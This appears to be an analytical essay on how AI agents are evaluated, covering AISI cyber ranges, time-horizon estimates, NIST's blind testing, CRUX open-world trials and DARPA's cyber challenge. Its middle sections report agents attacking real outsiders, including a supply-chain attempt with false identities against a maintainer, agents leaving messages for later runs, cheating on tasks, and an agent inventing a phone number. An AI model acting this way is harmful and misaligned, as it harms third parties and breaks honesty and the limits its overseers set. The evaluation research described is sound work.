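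In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute still described its cyber ranges as lacking active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts. In December it published results from Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates a fictional company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and endpoint protection (software that looks for malicious activity on each computer). The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

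AISI also didn't plant a route for the agent to find. The agent passes if it recovers, by any method, a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research network. This is a good way to combine exact scoring with an open-ended problem, because a checker needs to recognise only the final result and the agent can't pass by following a path the designers laid out. The disadvantage is that until some model succeeds, a failure could mean either that the model isn't capable enough or that the network has no exploitable flaw.

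GPT-6.2 Astra passed all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra passed all 11 runs it completed, and that an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never passed. Twelve passes in 12 runs give an exact 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100% for the pass rate, far narrower than the intervals from "The Last Ones".

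But in all those runs, a faulty router setting let the agents make their traffic look as if it came from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The pass rate is therefore highly repeatable, but it measures performance on an easier task than AISI intended. AISI plans to fix the setting and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

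Virtual machines make a range easy to copy and reset, but they also made this one less realistic. AISI had to turn off a group of Windows protections that a real company might have, including one that guards stored passwords, because they worked badly when one virtual machine ran inside another.

Zero Energy still has no people or AI systems that respond to an attack. It also lacks real users, cloud services and the old equipment that accumulates in an office. Some of these omissions make the range easier than a real network and others make it harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the NCSC that the results don't show a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. A regulator could reasonably conclude that companies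 with weak defences are at risk, but not that the models could get past an alert hospital security team.

These runs are cheap enough to repeat. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 100 runs would cost about $17,000. The range itself took AISI five months to build, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Once two models pass every time, the pass rate can't rank them. AISI can still compare their speed (GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours), but it needs a harder range to find out what either model can't do.

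### The live internet and its replacement

In July 2026, AISI ran a routine comparison of an old cyber range and a new one. It left the internet connection on so that the agents could download tools as a real attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. The agents attacked simulated networks, but the other systems they could reach over the internet were real.

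AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure one of its maintainers. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though in several cases only somebody's vigilance had prevented it.

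Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. One agent left messages and accounts on a public website for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI could reset its own range after each run but not the website. The internet connection made the test more realistic, but it also let earlier runs change the conditions of later ones, so 9 in 43 is not an ordinary estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves like this.

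The test had other faults. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended limits to solve the challenge. This can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because some with the correct instructions also acted outside the range. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several that they weren't. But they didn't specifically tell the agents how to limit their use of the internet, which AISI hadn't previously considered necessary.

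AISI can't say with confidence when the agents understood that their actions were real. Evaluators usually worry that a model will behave better if it recognises a test, but here a model may have behaved worse because it thought real people were part of a fictional exercise. If so, the runs are weak evidence of how the model would treat people in ordinary use.

In September, AISI went to the other extreme and had other language models produce the response to everything the tested agents did, so no message could reach a real person. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes how AISI gave the agents difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to be available by accident. TNW reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared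 with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Full simulation let AISI put each model in the same tempting situation many times without endangering anybody. It also kept the runs separate, since no agent could leave a message for the next. But an attack may succeed against a website simulated by a language model and fail against a real one, so the simulation is better evidence of what an agent will try than of what it can achieve. The results may also depend on which model simulates the website, just as τ-bench scores depend on which model simulates the customer. Running the simulation with several models in that role would test whether Astra's rate stays well above Sol's.

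The July runs are only a weak check on the simulated 6.3%. One run in 35 gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 15% for Sol, which includes 6.3% but also many other rates. The two tests also counted different kinds of behaviour.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a third option, which is to attack a real system that it owns. In an exercise published in July, it ran several models against the staging copy of its research platform, where engineers try out changes. The copy's defences and detection systems were identical to those of the live platform, making them as realistic as possible for that one platform. AISI, as the owner, had agreed to the test. All the models found weaknesses worth fixing. However, other teams can't easily repeat such a test, because few organisations would publish a working copy of their defences for strangers to attack.

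AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. This protected outsiders and removed a source of variation, but the models had to build or repair some of their own tools. A local store of common hacking software would supply some of the tools they couldn't download, in the same versions for every agent. For its ranges, AISI now plans to control internet access in detail and monitor runs as they happen.

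### How long a task can a model complete?

A range that AISI replaces every few months is of little use for measuring progress over several years. AISI and METR follow the trend with time horizons instead. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes with a given probability. METR mainly uses a probability of 50%. It fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

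P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. The measure lets METR put a model that can write a short program on the same scale as one that can work for a day, though the second model can't necessarily do everything a person does in a day.

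AISI applies the idea to short, self-contained hacking tasks and uses a stricter success rate of 80%. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI calculated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. With any single model left out, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

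To keep results comparable, AISI gives each model 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget on its ranges. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without the limit, the best models would pass so many tasks that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. AISI therefore accepts artificially low scores to measure a trend, but raises the budget to assess danger. That seems sensible as long as nobody takes the 16-minute figure as a limit on what an attacker could get from the model.

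AISI is running out of tasks hard enough to test the strongest models. Only six of its tasks take human experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview passed all six every time, even with the token limit. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and has only a few timings for the six longest. For tasks it hasn't timed, it relies on experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low.

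METR has the same problem on a larger scale. Its suite has 228 tasks, but only five would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. Suppose all five took exactly 16 hours, b were 1, and METR had to estimate the horizon from them alone:

| Passes on the five longest tasks | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 hours |
| 3 | 24 hours |
| 4 | 64 hours |
| 5 | No upper limit |

One extra pass can more than double the estimate. METR's actual method is more stable because it uses the whole suite, but a strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, and those passes provide little information about its limit.

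Cheating makes time-horizon estimates less reliable. If an agent passes a task by finding a leftover solution file, the estimate is higher when the run counts as a pass than when it counts as a failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating, and it calls none of these figures robust. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

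A fixed scoring rule would let another team reproduce any one of METR's three figures, but the team would still have to judge which one best describes the model. A figure that counts cheating as failure should matter most to a customer who wants honest work. But it may understate the agent's ability, because an agent that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly.

The trend is more reliable than the latest horizon estimates. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking tasks. The two bodies wrote different tasks in different fields, so an error in one suite is unlikely to explain both results. But they tested many of the same models and both relied on human timings, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two fully independent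 methods.

### Blind test data

NIST prioritises comparability in its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme began on 27 July 2026. Researchers and other experts supply original data and tasks, which NIST withholds from developers. NIST then tests every model with the same data, measures and scoring rules. Participation is voluntary.

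AITE starts with models that handle images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety video analysis, and doesn't yet test agents. NIST plans four phases. The first will include only a few outside models and tasks, and NIST expects to add other kinds of AI systems later. NIST warns that good results on the small initial collection won't necessarily predict performance elsewhere.

Keeping a test secret prevents developers from training on it and could also make it more realistic. A genomics laboratory may be willing to contribute a problem from its current work if NIST keeps the data private and tells the laboratory which models do best. If the same problem were in a public benchmark, it would no longer be a useful test once somebody posted the solution.

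Because NIST keeps the test questions secret, outsiders can't repeat the test and have to trust NIST to find its own errors, such as a wrong answer in the key. Repeated submissions also weaken the protection that secrecy gives. If a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will typically score nearly 4 points above the average. The developer could pick that version and appear to have improved the model without seeing any questions. NIST could limit this by restricting the number of submissions or by keeping some data for a final test. If a model runs on the developer's servers, NIST would also need the developer to agree not to keep the questions.

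Extending AITE to agents would be harder. A tester can hide a question until the model answers it, but an agent has to explore its environment and may record what it finds. The environment would need many hidden variants, as in the shop with 50 seeds, or somebody would have to replace it regularly.

### Could another institute get the same result?

The tests differ a lot in what a second institute would need in order to repeat them:

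| Test | What is fixed | What is real | Runs or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Tasks, simple harness, 2.5 million tokens | Individual hacking skills, with human timings for over a third of tasks | About 5 runs per task for recent models |
| AISI, "The Last Ones" | Network, goal, harness, 100 million tokens | A long attack across many machines, without defenders | 10 runs for recent models, 5 for some older ones |
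| AISI, Zero Energy | Network, software versions, goal | Business defences and no planted route, but nobody responds | 12 runs for each Astra model, one cut short |
| AISI, July 2026 comparison | Two simulated networks | The internet and the people on it | 122 runs across seven models |
| NIST, AITE | Secret data, measures, scoring | Problems from specialists | Three subject areas at first |
| METR, time horizon | Tasks and human timings | Long technical work | 228 tasks, five of 16 hours or more |

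Institutes have often worked together. The UK institute and its US counterpart jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. They found that it trailed the leading closed US models in hacking ability. Because anyone can download Kimi K3, other institutes can keep a copy and repeat the test later.

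When two institutes run a joint assessment, agreeing on the tasks, sharing the harness and combining their results, they can catch each other's mistakes. But a reader learns little about whether either would have got the same result alone, which an independent repetition would test. Shared tools such as Inspect make the institutes' scores easier to compare but also expose both to the same bugs.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has organised joint testing exercises. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members, including Singapore, Kenya and South Korea. One of its exercises aimed to improve methods for testing agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute published an account of this exercise in July 2025.

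Such an exercise can distinguish differences between institutes from chance if each institute does enough runs. If two institutes each ran the same range ten times with an agent that succeeds half the time, their pass rates would have to differ by more than about 44 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. One could report 3 passes and the other 7 even if their setups were identical. If each instead ran the same 100 tasks once, with the variation between runs typical of coding agents, a gap of more than about 9 points would be significant.

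To find that explanation, the institutes could exchange their setups. If the second institute uses the first one's files and gets the same score as the first, the cause lies in the harness, the limits or the grader, and they can change these one at a time. If the gap remains, they should look at the machines, the hosted model and the date of the runs. This works for a range like "The Last Ones", where an institute can hand over the whole environment. It can't do that with the live internet, which may have changed since the first test, and the first institute's agents may have left something there that affects the second's.

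## What can a few long trials in the real world show?

Some evaluators give up exact repetition and watch an agent attempt a single long task in the real world. Kapoor and colleagues call such tests open-world evaluations, and in 2026 they started a project, CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), to run them regularly. In the first CRUX experiment, an agent published an app in Apple's App Store. In a later one, agents tried and failed to write research papers good enough for a leading AI conference.

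### Five features and five levels

Kapoor and colleagues describe open-world evaluations by five features:

- Openness: the agent works in a real setting, with live users, services or platforms.
- Length: the task would take a person days or weeks.
- Number of tasks: there is only one task, or a few, so people can study each attempt closely.
- Human intervention: people may help the agent past obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test.
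- Method of evaluation: the conclusions come mainly from reading what the agent did, not from an average score.

A test doesn't need all five. Anthropic's C compiler experiment ran in an isolated environment, but Kapoor and colleagues count it because it was one long task that people supervised and judged in detail. Project Vend, in which a Claude agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's office with real customers, stock and money, is a more obvious case. The first version lost money, partly through excessive discounts. A later version made a profit each week, but journalists from the Wall Street Journal still talked the agent into giving its stock away. Cooperative simulated customers like those in τ-bench probably wouldn't have exposed that weakness.

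Open-world evaluations are the last level on a rough scale from simple tests to complex ones:

| Level | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | People rarely use models this way |
| Open-ended chat | WildBench | Conversations are short |
| Agent benchmarks that score only the outcome | SWE-bench, WebArena | The score doesn't show how the agent succeeded or failed |
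| Agent benchmarks with log analysis | METR's time horizon | The tasks are still predefined and isolated from the world |
| Open-world evaluations | Publishing an app | Other teams can't easily repeat them |

The same tasks can move along this scale if the grading changes. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of professional tasks, for experts to grade by hand, which makes it similar to an open-world evaluation. In a widely reported version, a language model grades the work instead, which makes the test more like a benchmark that scores only the outcome.

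### Getting an app past Apple

Benchmarks already measure whether agents can write code, so Kapoor and colleagues chose a task in which the code was the easy part. The agent had to build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review, which meant setting up security certificates, preparing screenshots, putting a privacy policy on a public web page, filling in compliance forms and answering any objections from the reviewers. The run would succeed if the app appeared in the App Store. The team also counted how often a person had to step in.

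The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness that can use a browser and run for days. It controlled a virtual Mac and had its own email account, Apple developer account and GitHub account for storing code. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50. The team then did two dry runs and fixed the faults they found in the setup before the main run. Both dry runs stopped before submission to keep test apps out of Apple's queue.

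In the main run, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, published the privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, and all but $25 of that went to checking on Apple's decision. The checks cost $35 an hour at first, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days. Without prompting, the agent cut this to $3 an hour by handing the checks to subagents (helper agents that didn't have to reread its whole history) and keeping shorter notes.

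People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's requirements or the setup. For example, Apple blocks simulated clicks on its two-factor login prompts, OpenClaw crashed once, and a person had to approve the app's release. The fifth intervention followed the agent's own failure to find login details that the team had already provided. When someone suggested reusing them, the agent found a different key still stored on the machine and carried on.

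People noticed another error only when they read the logs. Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent invented one instead of asking the team. Apple approved the app despite the invented number, a sound switch that did nothing, and a screenshot with obvious formatting errors. The approval is good evidence that an agent can get through Apple's review, but not that the app was good. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would have handled one.

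The invented number may be a side effect of the team's decision to tell the agent that it was in a test and that they would count avoidable requests for help. They thought hiding a test from a strong model was becoming hopeless, partly because future agents might read about CRUX online. Telling the agent also let them explain which requests wouldn't count against it, such as asking a person to solve a CAPTCHA. Without that explanation, it might have got stuck because it didn't ask for help it was allowed to have.

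They also reasoned that a success counts even if the agent knows about the test, but this reasoning doesn't apply to the agent's honesty. An agent may be more likely to make up a phone number when asking questions counts against it, so this run is weak evidence of how often it would make one up for an ordinary customer.

Spammers could use the same method to submit thousands of apps, so the team warned Apple four weeks before publishing the result.

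### Two unpublished research questions

Kapoor and colleagues planned a new CRUX experiment every month or two. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues reported on agents that attempted the main questions of two unpublished papers, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the findings or remember them from training. One author of each original paper reviewed the agent's version as if for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

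One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when changes in the data make a model that predicts from tables less accurate. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 for its own tokens, and further credit for experiments.

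Both reviewers rejected the papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents managed all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty rented machines without help. The reviewers found their initial ideas reasonable, but the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within a day, and wrote up negative results. The agent working on personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

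The agents also ignored some instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review. One agent never used its credit for the best AI reviewing tool available.

Kirgis and colleagues asked the original authors to judge because ordinary conference reviewing is unreliable. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same set of papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A researcher who has spent months on a question can probably judge an answer better than a conference reviewer can. But the original authors knew an AI had written the papers they were judging, and they may have preferred their own approaches.

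I would worry more about this if the human reviewers had been the only ones to make these criticisms. A subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form raised many of the same problems and never recommended acceptance. That makes bias a less likely explanation for the rejections, but both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the subagent would have accepted a good one.

OpenClaw may have held the agents back. A bug forced it to restart the agent's session 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent made many of the same mistakes, although it found a dataset with real changes to work on. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing.

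Twelve collaborators had recorded their predictions before seeing any results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents didn't. These records are useful because people who know the result when they read the logs can easily convince themselves that they had expected it. The core team also disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which may have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. The team plans to repeat the study with more papers and newer models.

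### One success and one failure

The App Store experiment shows that the agent could publish a simple app under those conditions, but a second attempt might easily fail. After one success in one run, the exact 95% confidence interval for an agent's success rate goes from 2.5% to 100%.

Ten successes in ten runs would raise the lower end of the interval to 69%, and raising it above 90% would take 36 successes in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to breathing apps, and a banking app might get much closer scrutiny.

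One failure gives an interval of 0% to 97.5%, the mirror image of the interval for one success, but a success is more informative about what is possible. Suppose an evaluator is deciding whether an agent almost never manages a task (one run in 1,000) or manages it half the time. A success is 500 times as likely under the second hypothesis, so it should multiply the odds of that hypothesis by 500. A failure is about twice as likely under the first, so it should only about halve those odds. A single run can therefore give a useful early warning but not much reassurance.

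The argument assumes that the team would have published a failure too. If 20 teams each tried a task on which agents succeed 2.5% of the time, the chance of at least one success would be 40%, and the public might hear only about that one. Kirgis and colleagues similarly complain that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to ordinary peer review and announce only the acceptances. An evaluator can largely prevent this by announcing the task and the number of runs in advance.

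If the two research papers count as two tries at the same kind of task, the interval for the success rate is 0% to 84%. But the logs make these failures more informative than the interval alone. Rejections caused by a lack of money or a CAPTCHA would be weak evidence about whether the agents could do research, but both agents had more than half of their token budget left and could have started again with a different approach. Similar faults had appeared in two pilot runs without extended reasoning, and they appeared again with GPT-5.6 Sol.

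This is fairly strong evidence about how these agents went wrong on these two questions, but much weaker evidence about AI research in general, because all five runs used the same two questions and other kinds of research may need less originality. Each agent also had to produce a paper and could not report that it had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed the agents towards negative results. Two-thirds of the surveyed collaborators thought limitations of the harness might explain a failure.

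A few runs are least useful for ranking agents. If two equally good agents each succeed half the time and get one run each, there is a 50% chance that one will pass and the other will fail. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and don't recommend open-world evaluations for choosing between models.

### What logs, records and budgets can fix

Kapoor and colleagues list other limitations. Another team can't repeat a run exactly, and the internet changes between trials. People reading the logs may miss important events, and it can be hard to separate the agent's work from the help it received. The researchers recommend publishing logs, recording every human intervention and reporting costs, each of which helps with some of these limitations.

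Published logs are most useful for finding events that earlier readers missed. *Transect* (2026) re-examines a 13-million-token run from the research study. If a token is about three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading the whole run would take about 650 hours. The team spent over a hundred hours analysing the study's logs, according to its own summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Subagents accounted for 89% of the run's tokens, so somebody who read only the main agent's log would miss most of what happened. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subagents made up or misreported results. The main agent caught all five, but a reader can't assume that it always would.

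When logs are public, outsiders can also estimate how many notable events everyone has missed. Suppose one reader finds ten events and a second, working independently, finds eight, including four of the first reader's ten, or 40%. If the second reader also found 40% of all events, there were about 20 in total. The two readers found 14 different events between them, so about six are still undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. The estimate is too low if some events are harder to spot than others, as a lie in a form probably is.

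Logs don't make a run reproducible. An outsider can use the log to confirm that the agent invented a phone number, but not to learn whether it would do so again. Researchers may also have to delay publishing logs. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed logs for one of their two questions because the original paper still wasn't public.

A record of interventions helps readers decide how much credit the agent deserves. Those who disagree with the team's classification can make their own count, for example by blaming the agent for choosing commands that crashed OpenClaw, if the log supports that. A success is less impressive if a person had to log in for the agent, but a failure is more convincing if the agent had help. In the research study, the reviewers rejected the agents' papers even after the team gave the agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite the papers more clearly.

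Reported costs make two trials somewhat easier to compare, since readers can see whether one agent had more money to spend. They also help explain failures. Too small a token budget can't explain why the Opus 4.8 agents failed, but it may partly explain the weak paper from GPT-5.6 Sol. Reported costs don't show how reliable an agent is, because measuring that requires more runs.

None of these remedies solves the problem of a changing internet, and publishing logs can make it worse. A future agent that has to publish an app could find the CRUX logs online and follow the steps that worked, so its success would be weaker evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar process. Apple may also change its app review in response to the team's warning. The paper on personality traits is now public, so a new agent with internet access could read the answer. To avoid this, Kirgis and colleagues can use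 a new unpublished paper each time, but if next year's agent gets a better review, they will have to work out whether the agent improved or the question was easier.

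## Could scheduled high-fidelity exercises supplement standard test suites?

Evaluators could get both comparable scores and realistic evidence by using two kinds of test. They would run every new model through a standard suite, which would supply the comparisons. At set intervals, say twice a year, they would also put several models through a high-fidelity exercise to check whether people's interpretation of the suite's scores still holds.

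The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already recommends "layered" testing, and Kapoor and colleagues plan regular CRUX trials. This proposal adds a rule for when the result of a realistic exercise should lead testers to change the standard suite.

### The same problems at the same hour

A programming contest can rank teams fairly even though it can't be repeated once the solutions are public. Every team gets the same new problems at the same time and has the same few hours to solve them. The difficulty of the problems therefore cancels out when two teams are compared, much as the effect of a shared seed does for two agents. Starting together also prevents a later team from learning the problems from an earlier one. As with refreshed benchmarks, though, scores from different years aren't directly comparable.

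DARPA, a US defence research agency, ran an event of this kind called the AI Cyber Challenge. Seven finalists from 42 teams built systems that combine language models with older tools to find and repair security flaws in open-source software. In the August 2025 final, the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them newly written so that they could not have appeared in any model's training data. They released the tasks in seven phases, and all the systems received each phase's tasks at the same time.

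According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later put that count at 25.

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. But Zhang and colleagues found that the second- and third-placed systems had stopped working partway through, after the third and fourth phases. Much of the winner's lead came from later phases. A crash is a real failure for a customer who wants software that runs unattended for six days, but it also prevents evaluators from learning which flaws the system could have found. Each system ran only once, so it is also unclear whether the crashes would happen again.

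Comparisons over time are weaker still. DARPA reported that the share of planted flaws found rose from 37% in the 2024 semifinal to 86% in the final. The final had different software, larger budgets and only the best teams, so the rise doesn't measure how much the systems improved. DARPA also revised the final's result after the event, lowering the count of planted flaws from 70 to 63, which raised the discovery rate from 77% to 86%.

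The ability carried over to other software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists later found 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects, including Android and Linux. They had months to do it, though, so this count isn't comparable to their results in the final.

### When laboratory results stopped matching the road

EU car regulators added a realistic test after a repeatable one failed. New cars once had to pass only a laboratory test, which ran them through a fixed cycle of speeds on rollers. From 2014, diesel cars could emit at most 80 milligrams per kilometre of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful pollutants.

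The European Commission's *Clean Mobility* (2019), a set of questions and answers, reports that diesels that had passed testing emitted 700 to 800 mg/km on average on the road. Other estimates were lower. *Bienkowska replies to EMIS Questions* had earlier given the Commission's figure as about 400 mg/km, and the research organisation ICCT (2014) measured an average of 7.1 times the limit.

The differences between cars matter more for AI testing than the average does. ICCT's best car emitted 1.0 times the limit and its worst 25.4 times, though both used the same type of exhaust treatment, so no single correction could have turned the laboratory results into road results.

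Regulators kept a laboratory test, in an improved version, and added a road test in which the car carries portable measuring equipment. In 2016 they only monitored the results. From September 2017, new models had to pass both tests. The road limit includes a margin over the laboratory limit, at first to allow for variation in both the procedure and the equipment. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) describes how the margin shrank:

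| Stage | Multiple of the laboratory limit | Road limit for diesels |
|---|---|---|
| New models from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| From 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| From September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has tested 117 cars on the road since 2015. All of the roughly 90 approved under the new rules met the road limits. The Commission reported that the latest diesels emitted only 20 to 60 mg/km.

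The road test probably accounts for much of the improvement, but regulators also tightened enforcement after the 2015 scandal over Volkswagen cars whose software recognised the laboratory test. Among the changes, the European Court of Auditors lists mandatory checks on cars already in use, new penalties and the right of third parties to run tests.

Even the road test has limits on temperature, altitude and driving style. Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *Euro 6d-temp/6d car emissions* (2020), a campaign group's factsheet, describes three newly approved diesels that emitted 2.3 to 4.2 times the laboratory limit when testers drove them more aggressively than the rules allow. Manufacturers had an incentive to meet the limit only within the tested conditions, and AI developers would have the same incentive.

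The comparison between car emissions tests and AI tests fails in three ways. First, laboratory and road tests both measure emissions in milligrams per kilometre, so the gap between their results is easy to interpret. If an agent completes 75% of the tasks in a suite but 55% of the different tasks in an exercise, the exercise tasks may just be harder. Second, manufacturers sell a car model for years, while an AI developer may replace a model within months. Third, a network's defenders react to an attacker, unlike the roads in a car test.

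### Attacks on live banks

EU financial rules also combine routine checks with occasional realistic tests. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), firms must test critical systems at least once a year, according to *DORA*, by the Austrian regulator FMA. Article 26, reprinted in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, also requires selected firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. In these tests, specialists imitate real criminals and attack the live systems behind the firm's important services. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the firm's defenders don't know it is a test. Afterwards, both sides replay it together.

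Banks already schedule realistic attacks on their own systems. The risk is acceptable because the owner consents, a small group inside the firm supervises, and the attackers stop when told to.

However, these tests examine the defender, whereas an AI exercise would examine the attacker. They mainly produce a list of one bank's weaknesses, which nobody needs to compare with another bank's, but comparing results would be much of the purpose of an AI exercise. Human testers also understand which systems are out of bounds. Organisers can't rely on an AI agent to observe the same limits, because some of the agents in AISI's July 2026 runs attacked real outsiders.

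### ARIA and its three levels

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme (ARIA) tried combining different tests of the same AI application. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels: model testing to confirm what an application can do, red teaming to stress it, and field testing to learn how people normally use it. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan a meal and plan a trip.

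In model testing, NIST used a few fixed prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by recommending a recipe with a forbidden ingredient. In field testing, people used it for their own purposes. Annotators then rated the conversations. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, from 0 to 10, with 10 as the highest risk. These are averages over the five annotator questions that appear at all three levels:

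| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| B, television | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| C, meal planning | 6.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

Fixed prompts made application A look safer than it was in ordinary use and application C look riskier. But there were only three fixed prompts for television, five for trips and eight for meals, so one awkward prompt could move a score a long way. The applications were also chatbots rather than agents, and NIST warns against comparing them with each other because each did a different task.

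ARIA had a way to combine conflicting results. In all three examples, NIST's overall risk score equals the worst of the scores from the three levels. This rule is cautious for assessing danger, but it would be a bad way to estimate average performance.

### A design for agents

Suppose the institutes that already run joint testing exercises decide to hold a hacking exercise twice a year, with eight models and twelve scenarios.

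Three months before the event, the organisers publish rules covering the tools, the time and token limits, what counts as success and how crashes are treated. They keep the scenarios sealed but publish a hash of the files, as a tester would for secret seeds. A month before, they hold a dry run on scenarios that won't count. DARPA's organisers held three unscored rounds, which Zhang and colleagues credit with preventing failures in the final.

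All the models then attempt the scenarios within the same fortnight. Each model gets five runs per scenario, in fresh copies of the network. The organisers randomise the order of the runs, which matters if human defenders take part, because they learn from each attack. Every model uses the suite's usual harness, so that a change of harness can't explain a gap between suite and exercise results. If money remains, the organisers can add runs in the harness that each developer recommends.

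The organisers also include 20 tasks from the standard suite. If a model scores 80% on these tasks in ordinary testing and 60% during the exercise, the difference comes from the setup or the model version, and the organisers should find the cause before they interpret the other results.

Two judges assess each run separately, without knowing which model produced it, and a third settles disagreements. Automatic checks alone would miss too much. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code repair the flaws from DARPA's final, two independent reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 repairs that had passed every automatic check. Judges will sometimes be unsure. In one set of ARIA ratings, annotators couldn't determine in 111 of 741 cases whether an application had broken its rules.

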